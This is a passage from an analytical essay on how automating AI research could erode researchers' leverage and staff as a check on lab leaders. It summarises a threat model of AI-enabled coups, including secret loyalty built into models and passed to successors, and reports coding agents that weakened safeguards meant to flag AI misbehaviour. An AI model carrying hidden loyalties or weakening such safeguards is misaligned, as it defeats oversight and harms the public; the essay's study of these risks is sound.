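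The ability to check results may also become scarce. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. As agents produce more research, a lab will need more people, or better agents, to find mistakes like these.

A lab may come to depend on a smaller group of researchers. If 20 people make all the important choices, they can agree to leave in a private conversation, without a public letter. In an earlier example, a competitor would have needed $2.1 billion to replace the unvested shares of 700 researchers, at $3 million each. For 20 researchers, it would need only $60 million. But the board could also afford to pay 20 people a great deal to stay, or could choose people who share its views.

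Agents may also weaken the ties between researchers. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues fix problems with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The star analysts who took colleagues with them to a new bank kept up their performance, but a researcher who relies on her lab's agents can't take them with her. She could rent agents from another company, and at OpenAI's median rate of $2,400 a day, a team of 50 would pay about $30 million a year. But the best agents may not be available to rent, since a lab can keep its newest model for its own staff.

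OpenAI's researchers already value agents highly compared with colleagues. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. By the formula, losing 40 percent of research labor would slow progress by 24 percent, while losing 30 percent of computing power would slow it by only 15 percent. Researchers who consider the two losses about equal must think computing power matters more, relative to labor, than it does in the formula. But the question was hypothetical, and respondents presumably didn't picture losing their own jobs, which made it easier to give up colleagues.

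Expectations about automation could affect a dispute before the technology is ready. Suppose the 90 researchers leave in December 2026, when the agents still can't work without them, and the board expects an automated researcher in March 2028. At a pace of 28, the lab would lose about 11 months of progress over those 15 months. A confident board might accept that loss, but the departures would probably also delay the automated researcher. The researchers have a reason to make their demands now, while the lab still needs them.

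### Losing staff as a check on leaders

If AI does replace the researchers, the lab's leaders will no longer need their consent. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider the dangers of this in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They focus on the seizure of a country, but much of their argument also applies to a company. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader would need fewer people to cooperate.

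Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could secretly build loyalty to one person into a system, which would then pass it on to the systems it helped create. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan and persuade better than their opponents. The heads of AI labs are especially well placed to do this because they get the most capable systems first.

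An AI workforce would also make it easier to keep a plan secret. Outsiders learned about OpenAI's exit agreements because former employees talked about them. A chief executive who needs 500 people to carry out a plan has to assume that one of them will object or contact a journalist, but the risk is much smaller with 20 people and many AI agents.

One reply is that AI systems could refuse too. Davidson and his coauthors recommend training them not to help with coups. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude similarly asks it to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as soldiers and employees have sometimes done. This might work well against a customer or a junior employee, but it is less reassuring against a lab's own leaders, because whoever controls training can remove the refusal. To guard against that, someone independent would have to inspect the model and how the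 lab trained it.

Leaders also cannot assume that agents will obey them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards designed to flag bad behavior by AI, according to EconoTimes. A leader might therefore hesitate to dismiss staff who can supervise the agents. But an agent that weakens safeguards is a poor substitute for an employee who refuses an improper order, so a lab that replaced staff with agents could lose this human check and still have unreliable agents.

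Another reply is that people still make the important decisions. OpenAI writes that its staff set research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". This is true for now, but mostly senior people make those decisions. If automation starts with routine work, it may replace the staff who are supposed to check the leaders before it replaces the leaders themselves.

The power of staff to leave may also be a limited check on a company's leaders. In 2023, OpenAI's staff overruled a board that was trying to restrain the chief executive. If AI agents had been able to run the company without its staff, the directors could have kept to their decision. Automation could therefore help a board that puts safety ahead of profit.

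A chief executive would probably gain more from automation than a board would. The directors may have the legal right to decide how the lab uses its agents, which Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but the chief executive would gain real authority by working with the agents every day and knowing what they are doing. Employees have sometimes told boards what executives did not, as Sutskever and Murati did when they complained about Altman. If the company had few employees, its board would need another source of information, such as outside evaluators with access to the lab's systems.

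Outsiders can also check a lab's leaders, whether or not the lab has human staff. A cloud provider can deny the lab access to its computers, and a government can refuse permission. But a provider that earns billions from a lab has little reason to confront its leaders over anything except money, and the US government still has no general power to block dangerous models.

A researcher whom AI replaces can no longer threaten to leave, but she keeps her vested shares and any votes attached to them. Employees who want a lasting say therefore have a reason to bargain for votes while the lab still depends on them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the company's trust. The founders could therefore also use employees' votes to weaken the trust.
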